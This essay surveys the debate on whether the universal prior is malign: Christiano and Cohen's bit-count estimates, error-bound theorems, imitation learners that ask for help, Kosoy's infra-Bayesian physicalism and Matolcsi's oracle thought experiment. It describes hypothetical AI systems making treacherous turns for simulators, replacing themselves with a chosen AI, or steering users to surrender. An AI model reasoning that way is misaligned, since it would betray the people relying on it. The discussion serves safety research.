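Christiano had ruled that rival out because it has to contain a description of the universal prior. Cohen thought the simulators face the same overhead, because advanced life can exist only in universes that support universal computation, or something close to it. He concluded that universes that organise themselves into simple computations should be at least as common as universes that organise themselves into simple life, and he counted the updated prior as a simple computation. He acknowledged that Christiano had thought about this a great deal and that intuitions could reasonably differ. However, even in a universe that supports computation,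 something has to set up the particular computation that prints this prior. Christiano's simulators do this themselves, whereas the setup has to be written into Cohen's program.

Cohen's comparison also cancels out the bits needed to single out the camera's data stream. Simulators who imitate all important data streams need about as many bits to specify this one as the direct program does. Whichever program is shorter therefore has the advantage at every important prediction, unless the two are very close in length. Christiano agreed with this conclusion.

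Cohen then gave point estimates for each step, each with a range that he thought had a 50% chance of containing the figure he would settle on after an hour's work.

| What the program has to specify | Point estimate (bits) | Range (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialists emerge | 18 | 10–50 |
| The machine has not yet begun to print | 18 | 10–30 |
| The inhabitants guess a controllable channel correctly | 40 | 18–150 |
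| They decide to imitate important data streams | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide on a treacherous turn | 5 | 1–12 |
| Total for the simulators | 96 | |
| Direct program for the anthropic update | 30 | 18–100 |

The simulators are 66 bits behind the direct program, so the odds against them are about 7 × 10^19 to 1. If these figures were right, the simulators could change the probability of an event by only about one part in 7 × 10^19, too little to affect any ordinary decision. The lowest figures in the first five ranges add up to 47 bits for the simulators, 17 more than the point estimate for the direct program. Within Cohen's ranges, the simulators can lead only if the direct program is longer than 47 bits, and at their own point estimates only if it is longer than 96. Cohen remarked that the ranges are fairly correlated, so a long direct program combined with low figures for the simulators is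 less likely than it looks.

The estimates are guesses, since neither man wrote the programs. Cohen left out the bits for the most basic machines, because he had no good sense of the number and it would add equally to both sides.

The last row before the total is five bits, which means that one civilisation in 32 plans a treacherous turn. Cohen thought the other 31 would try to survive and keep predicting accurately, whereas in 2016 Christiano had expected most civilisations to have an agenda. The last two steps together take 20 bits, so about one civilisation in a million tries to manipulate a prediction. Christiano found this fraction surprisingly low but "not totally indefensible", and thought it depended on how many resources the attempt would take.

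### Searching for beacons

Christiano objected more strongly to the first three rows. He pointed out that the direct program searches through many possible universes, while the simulator program in the table has to specify one universe with life, a delayed start and a channel that its inhabitants happen to guess. He thought a fairer rival would also search many universes, looking for some easily described pattern that a civilisation trying to influence the prior would make, and then print the message it finds there. The inhabitants would build these patterns as beacons for such a program to find. This single search would replace the first three rows, and most of the fourth, because beacons come mainly from civilisations that want to influence the prior.

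Cohen agreed that a search would save a significant number of bits. He had already lowered his estimate for guessing the channel from 40 bits to 25, with a range of 15 to 60, after Christiano asked what that row covered. He said that, by some definitions, finding a channel that a civilisation could control might take only 1 to 5 bits. The rest of the estimate comes from requiring the channel to carry bits in the way the inhabitants expect. With the 25-bit estimate, the simulators' total is 81 bits, and they are 51 bits behind.

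He also thought the beacon search would need extra bits, because the program has to combine the information from many beacons, or choose which one takes precedence, and then turn a physical pattern into a string of bits. He guessed, very tentatively, that the descriptions of the beacon search and the search for important data streams would be within 8 to 15 bits of each other. Christiano thought it extremely likely that the beacon search was easier. He said that for any version of the direct program, he could see an obviously simpler version that a sophisticated civilisation could exploit.

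The table below shows how much depends on this. Neither Cohen nor Christiano did the calculations in the last two rows, which combine Cohen's figures with different parts of Christiano's proposal.

| Assumptions | Simulators (bits) | Direct program (bits) | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's first estimates | 96 | 30 | 7 × 10^19 to 1 against the simulators |
| Guessing the channel takes 25 bits | 81 | 30 | 2 × 10^15 to 1 against |
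| Beacon search as long as the direct program, plus 20 bits for motives | 50 | 30 | a million to 1 against |
| Beacon search 15 bits shorter than the direct program, plus 5 bits for the treacherous turn | 20 | 30 | 1,000 to 1 in favour |

Cohen's opponents therefore don't have to reject all his figures. On his numbers, the simulators win only if the beacon search is shorter by the full 15 bits and no extra bits are needed to specify the decision to imitate. If the search saves 15 bits but the motives still take the full 20, the simulators are 5 bits behind, and the odds are 32 to 1 against them. They could still shift a probability by about 3 percentage points.

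The 2021 exchange also left open how many bits it takes to describe the inductor's universal machine in its own language, the quantity that had decided the January 2020 comparison. For the sake of argument, Cohen gave the simulators access to the right prior without counting any bits for it, and he thought a direct program could easily build on the same prior. His 30 bits for the direct program have to cover the description of the machine, but he did not say how many of them he allowed for it.

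As Christiano summarised it, Cohen's view was that the easiest way to specify an important prediction is to run a universe and pick an important decision from it, and that channels controlled by simulators are little or no easier to specify. Cohen agreed that this was about right, but Christiano found the view implausible. He still thought the comparison of lengths clearly favoured the simulators, and said his main remaining doubt was whether any sophisticated civilisation would want to try. Cohen asked him why a search for beacons should be so much simpler than a search for important data, and the discussion of the estimates ended without an answer.

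## What the convergence theorems rule out

The 2021 exchange was about how much weight simulators have before they make any false prediction. Theorems about the universal prior limit what they can do with that weight, however long the programs are.

### How much error, but not when

Suppose a program of K bits generates the data, or gives the true probability of each bit where the data are partly random. Solomonoff showed in 1978 that the inductor's total expected squared error is then at most

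K ln 2 / 2

up to an additive constant. Hutter (2000), in *Error Bounds for Universal Solomonoff Sequence Prediction*, states the result for sequences of bits. The error on a bit is the difference between the probability the inductor gave it and its true probability. The theorem squares these differences, adds them up over an endless sequence, and averages over the sequences that the program might generate. For a program of 1,000 bits, the total is at most about 347.

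The proof is short. The universal prior contains the true program with a weight of about 2^−K, so the inductor gives every sequence at least 2^−K times its true probability. Its log score can therefore never fall more than K bits behind the true program's. Sterkenburg proves this for every finite sequence, without averaging. The average shortfall is a sum with one term for each bit, and each term, in natural logarithms, is at least twice the expected squared error on that bit. Since K bits equal K ln 2 in natural logarithms, the total expected squared error is at most (K ln 2)/2. A later paper by Hutter gives a similar bound for other mixtures of predictors, replacing K ln 2 with ln(1/w), where w is the true predictor's weight.

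If the data are not random, the true program gives every bit probability one, and the inductor loses at most K bits in total. It loses at least one bit whenever it gives the true bit a probability of one half or less. If K is 1,000, that can happen at most 1,000 times in the infinite sequence.

The theorem limits the total error but not when the errors occur. The errors can all come in the first few thousand bits, or some can come after a trillion correct predictions. Even if only a thousand predictions in a trillion are bad, one of them could do great harm if it is about whether to switch on a dangerous machine.

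*Monotone Conditional Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov and Hutter, 2005) bounds the future loss of an inductor that has already seen some data. A simple bound of this kind treats the programs' current shares as their starting weights. If the intended program now has a share of 2^−100, the inductor can lose at most 100 more bits, and its total future squared error is at most about 35. These limits don't change as long as the simulators predict honestly.

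### What a false prediction costs

In the invented example used to explain Christiano's argument, the simulators are 100 bits ahead of the intended program, which puts their odds against it at about 10^30 to 1. Each time they give the true bit a chance of 1 in 1,000, they lose about ten bits of that lead. After ten such errors, their odds have fallen to about 1.3 to 1.

| Chance the simulators give the true bit | Bits lost each time | Errors that 100 bits allow |
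|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 in a billion | 30 | 3 |

The simulators' loss depends on how confident their false prediction is, not on its length. Suppose they assign a probability of 1 in 1,000 to an honest forecast of next year's camera footage and the rest to a forgery ten million bits long. When the real footage contradicts the forgery, they lose about ten bits. Only the honest forecast is left after that, so they lose nothing more.

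The simulators lose far fewer bits on small distortions if even the intended program can give only probabilities. Suppose a machine has a 1 percent chance of failing and the simulators report 0.1 percent. They lose about 0.02 bits on average, so 100 bits would be enough for nearly 5,000 such understatements. Whether a limit of this kind protects anyone depends on how much harm one false prediction can do.

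### Wentworth's review and the missing feedback

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, relied on the long-run guarantee in his review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. Xu had written that simulators cannot predict well in every world but can specialise in the worlds they care about. Wentworth replied that, given unlimited data, no computable method predicts better than the universal prior in any computable world. Simulators who keep distorting predictions in a world they care about therefore lose their influence there too. He concluded that the problem must go away if the inductor sees enough data before anyone asks it for an output, though nobody can compute how much is enough.

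This argument is right about influence that simulators repeatedly try to exert. It gives less protection against a single false prediction because, as Christiano pointed out in his exchange with Cohen, the data that show it to be false arrive only after the decision.

Wentworth also described where the guarantee fails. It covers computable worlds, and the universal prior is not computable, so it does not cover a world that contains another inductor of this kind or one whose behaviour depends on the inductor's output. He gave three examples:

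- AIXI, the agent that acts on the universal prior's predictions, affects its own future data by its actions.
- In a story called *Predict-O-Matic*, a predictor's forecasts can make themselves come true.
- Someone could use a copy of the inductor to find out what the original will predict, then arrange for the opposite to happen.

Real predictions do influence the world, so Wentworth expected the problem to carry over to realistic uses. But he argued that the prior is malign only in the environments where people already knew Solomonoff's method breaks down. He expected that a better theory of predictors that are part of the world they predict would remove the problem without separate work on malign agents.

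Christiano replied that two conditions are enough for malign behaviour: the inductor gets no feedback on some important decisions, and agents in the prior can recognise those decisions. The agents can then limit their false predictions to cases where no data will contradict them. In the sealed-room case, people might trust the predicted answer and cancel the year of thought. The real answer would then never arrive, so the simulators would lose no weight.

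He doubted that a better theory of embedded predictors would help. He thought that replacing Solomonoff's method with a reflective oracle would leave the same problem, and that a being in a computable universe who estimated features of the universal prior by mathematical reasoning would be vulnerable in a similar way. He agreed that the malign prior does not matter if people get feedback on every important decision and have time to recover from a catastrophe.

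Wentworth liked the emphasis on feedback but thought catastrophes were less central. He argued that if people can tell which answer is right in every class of decisions that an agent in the prior might recognise, they can train the inductor on examples from each class before relying on it. Christiano answered that people also have to find the relevant cases, either by searching in advance or by learning from mistakes in use. If the first mistake is fatal, only searching in advance helps.

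Christiano also conceded that the malign prior is unlikely to be very important in realistic cases. He wrote that the problem arises when people are much weaker than the agents inside their prior, a situation they should avoid for other reasons. An inductor that finds and runs a program much smarter than its users is a poor use of computing power, since the users could have been that smart themselves. Another commenter objected that an inductor might reason about the simulators without running them, and so waste nothing. Christiano agreed that this was better, but still thought it was a bad way to learn about the world.

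Charlie Steiner's August 2022 post takes a similar position in its title, "The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal." Both claims can be true, because simulators could control the prior's predictions at important decisions and still do little harm if nobody relies on it for decisions without feedback.

### Asking for help when hypotheses disagree

An inductor could also refuse to predict when its hypotheses disagree. Christiano warned that such thresholds fail once simulators have more than 99.9999999 percent of the weight, so the honest program has to be within about 30 bits of theirs. The other commenter thought such thresholds would be workable with a prior whose hypotheses contain no bridge rules, which link a physical world to an observer's data.

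Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, worked out a version of the idea. Their learner tries to act as a human demonstrator would, and can ask the demonstrator to choose an action in its place. It keeps a set of models of the demonstrator and updates their weights whenever the demonstrator acts. At each step it does the following:

1. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and those ranked above it.
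2. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns to it.
3. It chooses an action with these probabilities, and uses whatever probability is left over to ask the demonstrator.

If two kept models give one action probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and the only alternative 0.1 and 0.4, the lowest probabilities for the two actions are 0.6 and 0.1. These sum to 0.7, so the learner asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.3. If a simulator program gives the right action a probability of 1 in 1,000 while the true model is certain of it, the learner asks with probability 0.999. A treacherous turn then almost always leads to a question instead of a false prediction, and the simulators still lose ten bits of weight relative to the true model.

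The theorems assume that the true model of the demonstrator is among the learner's models. The two that compare what happens under the learner with what would have happened under the demonstrator also assume that the world responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it. Let *w* be the true model's starting weight and A the number of possible actions. The true model stays in the kept set forever with a probability of at least 1 − α/*w*. The learner asks less and less often, because the cubes of its probabilities of asking, added up over all time, have an expected total of at most

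A (24/*w* + 12) / α³

The learner's behaviour converges to the demonstrator's as long as the true model stays in the set. An event that would have been extremely unlikely had the demonstrator acted throughout also has a limited probability under the learner. This result is stronger than the ordinary error bound because it covers the learner's whole history of actions, including the moments when an error would matter most.

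The bounds are very loose. If *w* is 1/1,024, α is a hundredth of that, and there are two actions, the true model stays in the set with a probability of at least 99 percent, but the bound on the sum of cubes is about 5 × 10^19. Even for a single step, the bound on a bad event's probability falls below 1 only if the demonstrator's probability of causing it is below about 10^−1,600,000. If α stays proportional to *w*, each extra bit in the true model's length raises the bound on the sum of cubes about sixteenfold.

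Cohen and colleagues call this dependence a weakness, and suggest that watching the demonstrator for a while first would usually raise the true model's weight. In their toy example, the learner recommends restaurants to three fussy clients and has about half a million models. Over 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run across 20 runs, and no client left. If the models start with equal weight, the theorem's limit on the sum of cubes is about 2 × 10^50. The example shows that the learner can ask for help far less often than its guarantee allows, but each model is only a list of twelve probabilities, and none of them can plan a treacherous turn.

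### Whether simulators could outweigh the truth by too much

Cohen presented the result in a forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. The inner alignment problem is the risk that a learning process selects a model with aims of its own. In the comments, Christiano asked what happens when very many models are wrong, each at a different step. The learner would have to ask a question each time, so the number of questions could grow in proportion to 1/*w*. Cohen agreed that this was the worst case but thought it unrealistic at the start, when most wrong models would fail on ordinary data and each observation could eliminate a large fraction of them. Once only competent models remained, the number of questions would depend on the ratio of treacherous weight to true weight.

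Christiano thought this ratio could be impractically large. For models that take a trillion bits to describe, he would not be surprised if the intended model took 100 bits more than a treacherous one. If the number of questions were proportional to the ratio, it could then reach 2^100, or about 10^30.

Cohen expected the intended model to be shorter, since a treacherous one also has to decide when to depart from the truth. Christiano answered, much as he had in 2018, that a program can be shorter than one that does only part of the same work. He added that if Cohen's argument worked, people could use the shortest model and would not need a learner that asks for help.

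Cohen and Christiano also discussed whether the weight or the number of treacherous models matters more. Cohen pointed out that the learner needs only one question to stop a single model with *n* times the true model's weight, provided α is small enough to keep the true model in the set. Christiano replied that if one treacherous model is 100 bits shorter than the intended one, about 2^100 others are also shorter, since adding useless bits to it produces variants. Cohen saw no reason for these models to err at different times to help one another. Christiano argued that each would err when the learner was unlikely to ask, and that some would succeed if they outnumbered the questions the learner could ask.

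Another commenter showed how the choice of α matters. In the commenter's example, ten billion models have equal weight, and all except the true one plan to kill the demonstrator at the same moment. With α at one in 10,000, the learner keeps 10,000 models, and the true model has only a one-in-a-million chance of being among them. If it is left out, the kept models all agree, and the learner kills the demonstrator without asking. With α at 10^−11, the learner keeps every model and asks. But each tenfold reduction in α raises the limit on the sum of cubes a thousandfold.

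A participant in the thread sketched a rule that needs fewer questions when deterministic models make yes-or-no predictions. It assumes that the true model has a prior weight of at least δ and that all malign models together have at most ε. The inductor first discards models with weight below δ. It then outputs an answer only if the models that predict it outweigh the rest by more than ε, or if no model disagrees. Otherwise it asks for the true answer. At first, each question eliminates about half of the remaining weight. Once about ε remains, each question eliminates at least one model of weight δ or more, so about ε/δ further questions are enough.

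If δ is 2^−300 and ε is 2^−290, the total is about a thousand questions. If ε is 2^−200, it is about 10^30. Christiano agreed that the sketch settled the matter for deterministic predictions, but he expected the number of questions to grow with the square of ε/δ when predicting people who act partly at random. He thought there was a significant probability that ε/δ was 2^100 or more. He also worried that running every plausible model would multiply the computation needed, and that many systems might stop to ask for help at the same moment.

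The same participant suggested shrinking the ratio by changing the prior. A program would still describe a universe, but the output channel would come from a large randomly chosen machine, so a complicated channel would lower the intended program's prior probability only slightly. Christiano said he had tried a similar idea but ran into trouble with giant universes that perform every possible computation and leave the channel to pick out the useful one. The participant replied that picking one out this way would be much less likely than writing the program directly. Christiano still feared that an attacker could exploit any remaining gap in the prior.

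Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, return to the comparison of program lengths, which determines the ratio. They defend Cohen's view from the 2021 exchange that a program that samples important data directly is much simpler than one in which intelligent beings choose to broadcast it. They call the beings' scheme somewhat impractical and its payoff extremely abstract. If they are right, an honest program outweighs the simulators, which would then pose little danger to a learner that asks for help.

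Cohen and Hutter add that if the version with intelligent beings were simpler, people should also believe it about their own lives and suspect that something like Descartes' demon has been supplying everything they observe. They offer this as a reason to reject it, though Veedrac had been willing to accept a similar consequence in 2020.

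## Versions that do without Solomonoff induction

Vanessa Kosoy and David Matolcsi take the simulator scenario more seriously than Cohen and Hutter do. Both argue that it threatens many kinds of powerful reasoners, not just those that use the universal prior, as in Christiano's version. They disagree about what makes a reasoner vulnerable.

Xu blamed the prior's strange notion of simplicity and so hoped that a speed prior might help. Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, disagreed with this diagnosis in a review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. She thought Solomonoff induction only makes the problem easier to discuss. A real AI system cannot simulate other universes exactly, so its reasoning about them is hard to formalise. An inductor with unlimited computing power avoids this difficulty, but using one makes the conclusion look like a peculiarity of that inductor.

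### The Holy One

Her review makes the case with a story. A being wakes without memories inside a chalk circle, where seven wizards tell it that they have summoned it to save their world from creatures that are about to break in from outside the cosmos. The being, whom the wizards call the Holy One, strongly wants to help whoever summoned it. It soon understands this world's laws far better than the wizards do, and the repair looks easy. But it keeps wondering why it is the Holy One and not one of the wizards, a milkmaid or a clump of water in the sea.

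The Holy One develops "metacosmology", the study of which universes with simple laws produce intelligent life and what their civilisations are like. It cannot predict any of these universes in detail, but it can estimate some statistics across all of them. It concludes that many simple universes contain civilisations inclined to simulate a world like its own. These civilisations would concentrate on the Holy One's point of view and record it in the simplest places they can control. The hypothesis that the Holy One lives in such a simulation explains the world's laws no better than ordinary physics does, but it explains very well why the Holy One finds itself being the Holy One. It decides that the simulators are its true summoners and resolves to serve them. In an alternative ending, it works out how they will alter the simulation later and expects the world to change accordingly.

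Kosoy draws three conditions from the story:

- The reasoner favours simple explanations.
- Its hypotheses refer directly to its own actions and observations. Kosoy calls such an agent cartesian, because it treats itself and its environment as separate things.
- It can reason well enough to do metacosmology.

Kosoy argues that any powerful agent needs a bias towards simplicity, and that relying on a system to be too weak for metacosmology is dangerous because the protection disappears as systems improve. She concludes that a robust defence probably has to do away with cartesian hypotheses. Nothing on her list requires an uncomputable prior, and she thinks the attack could also work on speed priors and neural networks. Her account is informal, and she leaves a formal analysis for later.

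### What bridge rules cost

A physical theory describes particles and fields, not a camera's pixels. To predict those pixels, a cartesian agent needs both the theory and a set of bridge rules, which specify where in the universe the agent is and how to translate the physical state there into its observations. If the agent also acts, the rules must translate its actions into physical events.

For a pure predictor, the bridge rules do the job of a program's output channel. In the earlier invented example, they account for 270 of the intended program's 300 bits.

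In Filan (2022), *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Kosoy explained how simulators exploit this. They simulate the AI system's observations and write them into something like electron spins, which are much easier to describe in terms of basic physics than pixels are. The system then has to choose between an ordinary universe with long, arbitrary-looking bridge rules and a simulation with short ones. As an illustration, without deriving the figure, Kosoy suggested that the simulation hypothesis might be 100 bits shorter, which would make it 2^100 times as probable.

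In Kosoy's example of a treacherous turn, the simulators predict something wonderful if the system replaces itself with an AI of their choosing and something horrible if it does not. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, mentioned a variant in which the simulators predict disaster if the system ever departs from a certain policy. A system that always follows the policy never learns that the prediction was false. Kosoy agreed that agents that choose actions are worse off here than pure predictors, because no data can refute a prediction about an action the agent did not take.

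She also gave an example with no simulators in it. Somebody throws a towel over a robot's camera, and every pixel goes black. A cartesian agent has to take seriously the hypothesis that physics is normal until all the pixels are black, and that some physical constant then changes. "All pixels black" is a simple event in the agent's own data, so the extra clause adds few bits. If it added 20 bits, this hypothesis would have about a millionth of the weight of ordinary physics. A physicist would give it far less, because a law of nature that depends on one particular camera is very contrived. Simulators take advantage of this bias, which cartesian agents already have.

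### Looking for one's own source code

Kosoy and Alexander Appel published a proposed remedy, infra-Bayesian physicalism, in late 2021. A physicalist hypothesis describes the universe from no particular point of view. The agent knows its own source code and searches the described universe for places where that code is running. It expects to observe the inputs that the code receives there. The same mathematical procedure, the "bridge transform", performs this search for every hypothesis, so no hypothesis needs its own bridge rules.

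"Infra-Bayesian" refers to how the agent handles uncertainty. An agent cannot hold a complete description of the universe that contains it, so none of its hypotheses can be right in every detail. Kosoy and Appel therefore let a hypothesis be a set of probability distributions rather than a single one. One hypothesis might predict every even-numbered bit and leave the odd-numbered bits open. The agent chooses the policy with the best expected result under the least favourable distribution in the set. The search for source code also depends on this kind of uncertainty. If an agent is certain that 2 + 2 is 4, it learns nothing by asking whether the universe is computing 2 + 2, because the answer is always yes.

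In the invented example, the intended hypothesis would shrink from 300 bits to the 30 that describe the real universe. Simulators could no longer gain anything from a short output channel. If their own universe took only 20 bits to describe, they would still be ahead, but by a factor of about 1,000 instead of 10^30. Kosoy claims roughly that malign hypotheses would survive, but without an astronomical advantage over the true one.

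She also conjectures that physicalist agents in the same universe would come to agree with each other. Aumann's agreement theorem says that reasoners who share a prior and know each other's estimates cannot keep disagreeing. Cartesian agents do not really share a prior, because each one's hypotheses are about its own observations. An AI system can therefore conclude that it is in a simulation while its user, who has seen the same evidence from another position, rightly does not. Under physicalism this disagreement should not occur, but Kosoy had not proved the conjecture or stated it exactly.

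The framework's mathematics requires that its agents never prefer a universe that runs fewer computations, so they must always regard the destruction of the universe as the worst outcome and can never regard the creation of an extra, disconnected world as bad. A reader pointed out that people can easily imagine outcomes worse than death, and Kosoy replied that she did not know how to model such people as agents of this kind. About a year later she still called this problem the strongest objection to the framework, and every solution she knew required accepting something philosophically odd.

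It is also uncertain how much a designer's choice would matter, since a cartesian agent might arrive at physicalism by itself. AIXI cannot, because a physicalist hypothesis has to include the agent's source code, and AIXI, being uncomputable, has no finite source code. An agent that can run short versions of its own code on a computer might be able to do so. Kosoy suggested that humans did something similar when they gave up the idea that the Earth is the centre of the universe. Learning physicalism this way may be unsafe, because the cartesian agent would do it by adopting a hypothesis that is itself a physicalist agent. That inner agent would aim to score well as a hypothesis, and it could have bad aims of its own.

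### Whether the remaining gap is small enough

Wentworth, who traced the problem to worlds that contain the inductor, had mentioned infra-Bayesianism as a possible solution. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth notes a similar limitation of Solomonoff induction, which does not expect to be running on a computer. Christiano agreed that removing bridge rules takes away one of the simulators' advantages, but thought they would keep a large one from step 5, since they would still concentrate on influential decisions. He did not think physicalism alone would narrow the gap to the 30 bits or so that a safeguard based on disagreement can tolerate.

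Kosoy asked why not, since a hypothesis without bridge rules consists only of laws of physics, and she could not see what a malign hypothesis would explain about those laws that the true one would not. Christiano's reply did not address this. If the search for source code already singles out the agent's data stream for every hypothesis, it is unclear what simulators would still save in step 5. Neither Kosoy nor Christiano worked out an example.

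Christiano himself suggested changing how the agent uses its predictions. He described an agent that has preferences about the world and chooses actions by their expected consequences, using induction only to learn how its choices affect what it values. Malign hypotheses would still dominate this agent's forecasts of its own experiences, but not its judgements about what it cares about. He warned that the protection fails if designers define the agent's values by induction on its experiences, for instance by having it observe a person and learn what that person wants. Kosoy replied that physicalism already works in much this way, because a physicalist agent evaluates whole policies and has no separate forecasts of its own experience.

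Kosoy also asked whether an AI might sometimes be right to believe in simulators. Suppose metacosmology explained the exact value of a physical constant as the value that simulators like to use, and no other theory explained it. She thought it would then be rational for the AI to reason about the world by reasoning about the simulators. A defence that excluded all simulation hypotheses would also exclude this one.

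### Why a human-like reasoner would believe it

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, thought the Holy One reasoned in a very unhuman way. A human would come to like the ideas of helping the chief wizard, helping their summoner and saving the cosmos, rather than having a single desire to help whoever summoned them. Normally the same action would serve all these motives. If an abstract argument made them conflict, the human would usually act on the concrete motive. Byrnes was confident that no metacosmological argument could motivate him to stab his family. He suggested building AI systems that notice such conflicts and look for a plan that is good in every respect, or else stop and ask a person.

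Kosoy answered with a harder case. Suppose someone became highly confident that the simulators would send his whole family to hell unless he stabbed them, and that if he did, the simulators would revive them and send everyone to heaven. Stabbing them for their own good would feel wrong, but surgeons cut people open for their own good, and religious believers have done terrible things to avoid hell. She compared Byrnes's proposal to the confidence thresholds she had discussed with Christiano. In her view, a system that stops at every small conflict would stop constantly, but if it tolerates small conflicts, the malign hypotheses would prevail, because a cartesian agent considers them astronomically more probable.

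Byrnes found it hard to imagine being more than 95 percent sure of any argument of this type. Even if everything within the argument pointed to a simulation, he would still doubt whether metacosmology was the right thing to be thinking about. Kosoy thought this doubt only reflected how little anyone knows about the subject. Their disagreement bears on the size of the attack. Someone who thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the whole line of reasoning is mistaken, and who would ignore the simulators in that case, can never assign them odds of 2^100 to 1. The cartesian agent reaches such odds because it judges hypotheses by description length alone.

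Byrnes then asked whether Kosoy would side with the attackers if she studied metacosmology long enough. If she would not, an AI with similar priors should be able to resist too, perhaps by inventing the same defence or reading her post. Kosoy answered that the attack depends on the point of view. The simulation hypothesis is convincing to the Holy One, whose position is remarkable, and less so to a milkmaid, whom nobody has a reason to target. A person's ability to resist is therefore weak evidence that an AI on which important decisions depend could do the same.

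Byrnes also doubted that programmers would have enough control over a system's hypotheses to leave out bridge rules, since human genes do not seem to build any particular version of them into the brain. Kosoy replied that programmers do have this control, because they write code that works well for some hypotheses and badly for others. Byrnes preferred to make an AI averse to using anthropic reasoning to rethink its basic picture of the world. Kosoy could imagine training a system this way but did not think it would be easy.

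### Matolcsi's oracle

Matolcsi's *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) makes the argument without bridge rules. Matolcsi imagines that humanity has built a superintelligent oracle that honestly predicts what people will observe after each possible decision. An alien civilisation demands territory. People ask the oracle how likely their president is to approve of the outcome ten years later if they go to war, and how likely if they give in. On any ordinary calculation, war is the better choice.

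The oracle recommends surrender. It reasons that simulating a lone oracle facing a great decision takes few resources, so there may be millions of such simulations for every real case, and it is probably in one. Anyone who runs them may want to influence real oracles. Human values seem unusual, and the aliens' values are probably more common among civilisations. A simulated oracle will therefore see the president approve more often if it advises surrender, and the oracle honestly reports this.

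Matolcsi tells this as a story. Its premises are roughly these:

1. The oracle reports the probability of its own future observations.
2. Simulated oracles in this situation vastly outnumber real ones, and an oracle cannot tell from its evidence which kind it is.
3. Enough of the simulators want to influence real decisions, and they make later observations in the simulation depend on the oracle's answer.
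4. The oracle can estimate, better than chance, which answer the simulators favour.
5. Real people act on what the oracle tells them.

So the simulators' preferences determine what real people do, even though the oracle never lies and nothing passes from the simulations to the real world.

The simulators need little agreement among themselves to change which option the oracle favors. Suppose the president would really approve of war with a probability of 90 percent and of surrender with a probability of 20 percent, and there are a million simulated oracles for each real one. If the president approves only of surrender in 60 percent of the simulations and only of war in the other 40 percent, the oracle reports about 60 percent for surrender and 40 percent for war. The real probabilities have almost no effect on its answer.

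Matolcsi blames two features of the arrangement. One is that the oracle's probabilities differ from the humans' because the oracle is in a different position. In Matolcsi's example, a farmer whose planet goes to the aliens protests that nobody would simulate a poor farmer in such detail just to influence an oracle. The oracle agrees that this would be a good argument if the farmer existed. Kosoy makes the same point with a milkmaid.

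He thinks the more serious mistake was to ask for probabilities at all. A real decision determines what happens to large parts of a universe, whereas a decision in a simulation that takes little compute affects only that simulation. People who care about consequences should weight each case by how much depends on it. If the real decision matters a billion times as much as a simulated one, the real case counts 1,000 times as much as the million simulations combined, and the figures return to about 90 percent for war and 20 percent for surrender. Christiano had recommended much the same approach to Kosoy, and the first people to reply on the forum to Christiano's 2016 post had considered it under the name "updateless decision theory".

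Matolcsi applies this to himself. He thinks he is probably in a small simulation whenever he writes about simulations, and that the simulation may end with a thank-you message in the sky. He would still refuse a $100 bet that the message will appear, because the money would be worth something only in worlds where no message appears.

### Where the universal prior comes in

Matolcsi compares the number of simulated oracles with the number of real ones. An infinite universe may contain infinitely many of each, in which case the comparison has no meaning without a rule for weighting them. One such rule gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions, and to moments within a universe that can be picked out by shorter descriptions. As Matolcsi understands it, an oracle that predicts by this rule is using the universal prior. Simulators then gain weight by living in a simple universe and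 placing a single simulation somewhere easy to describe, rather than by running many simulations as in the finite version.

Both kinds of advantage can be measured in bits. Under the universal prior, a million simulated copies that are each as hard to locate as the real oracle together have about a million times its weight, a 20-bit advantage. Simulators in a universe like ours could therefore outweigh the real oracle without a simple universe or a simple channel, if they ran enough copies and each copy was no harder to locate than the real oracle.

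This is why Matolcsi thinks that much of the earlier debate was a distraction. He considers it basically irrelevant whether life can arise in very small Turing machines, whether its inhabitants can control simple locations, and how anyone could reason about an uncomputable prior. The simulators can live in a universe like ours, and the oracle needs only reasonable guesses about them. He goes a little too far, because he also says that most of his reasoning assumes an infinite universe. Moments must then be weighted somehow, and whether the simulated oracles outweigh the real ones depends on the choice of weighting. Matolcsi finds it "wacky" to weight moments by description length, but has no better proposal.

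### Objections to the oracle

Several commenters thought the oracle was a bad one because it performs well in simulated worlds and terribly in the real one, where its users need it. One suggested designing an oracle whose goal is to give its makers accurate answers in the real universe, so that it would ignore how it performed in simulations. This is close to Matolcsi's own remedy, but nobody in the thread said how to specify the real universe to a machine. A similar difficulty arose in 2016, when participants discussed telling a system to ignore simulation hypotheses.

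Another commenter thought that a predictor would avoid the problem if it asked only which program might have generated its past experiences. But a user of the universal prior already asks that question, and Christiano's argument starts from it.

A self-described long-time puzzled reader liked the removal of the mathematics but found the remaining story implausible. To this reader, the oracle seemed to make an elementary error in concluding that it was in a simulation, and then to pursue approval there. The story also assumed a great deal about what the simulators wanted. Matolcsi replied that the oracle had made no error, because most beings in its position are in simulations, and that it was not pursuing anything, only reporting what it expected to observe. His reply did not address the assumption about the simulators' aims.

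One commenter argued that almost any set of values is equally consistent with running simulations, so no amount of computing power would reveal what the simulators want. Another suggested that humans who had won the war might later run their own simulations to influence the oracle in the opposite direction. Matolcsi expected a superintelligent system to learn at least something about the distribution of values, and the example above needs only a 60–40 split. He added that all possible simulators would like people to hand power to an AI that works out what simulators in general want and serves them. This answers the claim of complete ignorance, but it assumes that simulators with different values would settle for a share.

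Another objection is that the argument is a form of Pascal's mugging, in which someone demands five dollars and threatens an astronomical number of people if you refuse. On this view, an agent that gave in to such threats would soon lose everything, so training would remove the tendency long before a system became superintelligent. Matolcsi agreed that training would not produce oracles like his, and called the argument mostly a thought experiment.

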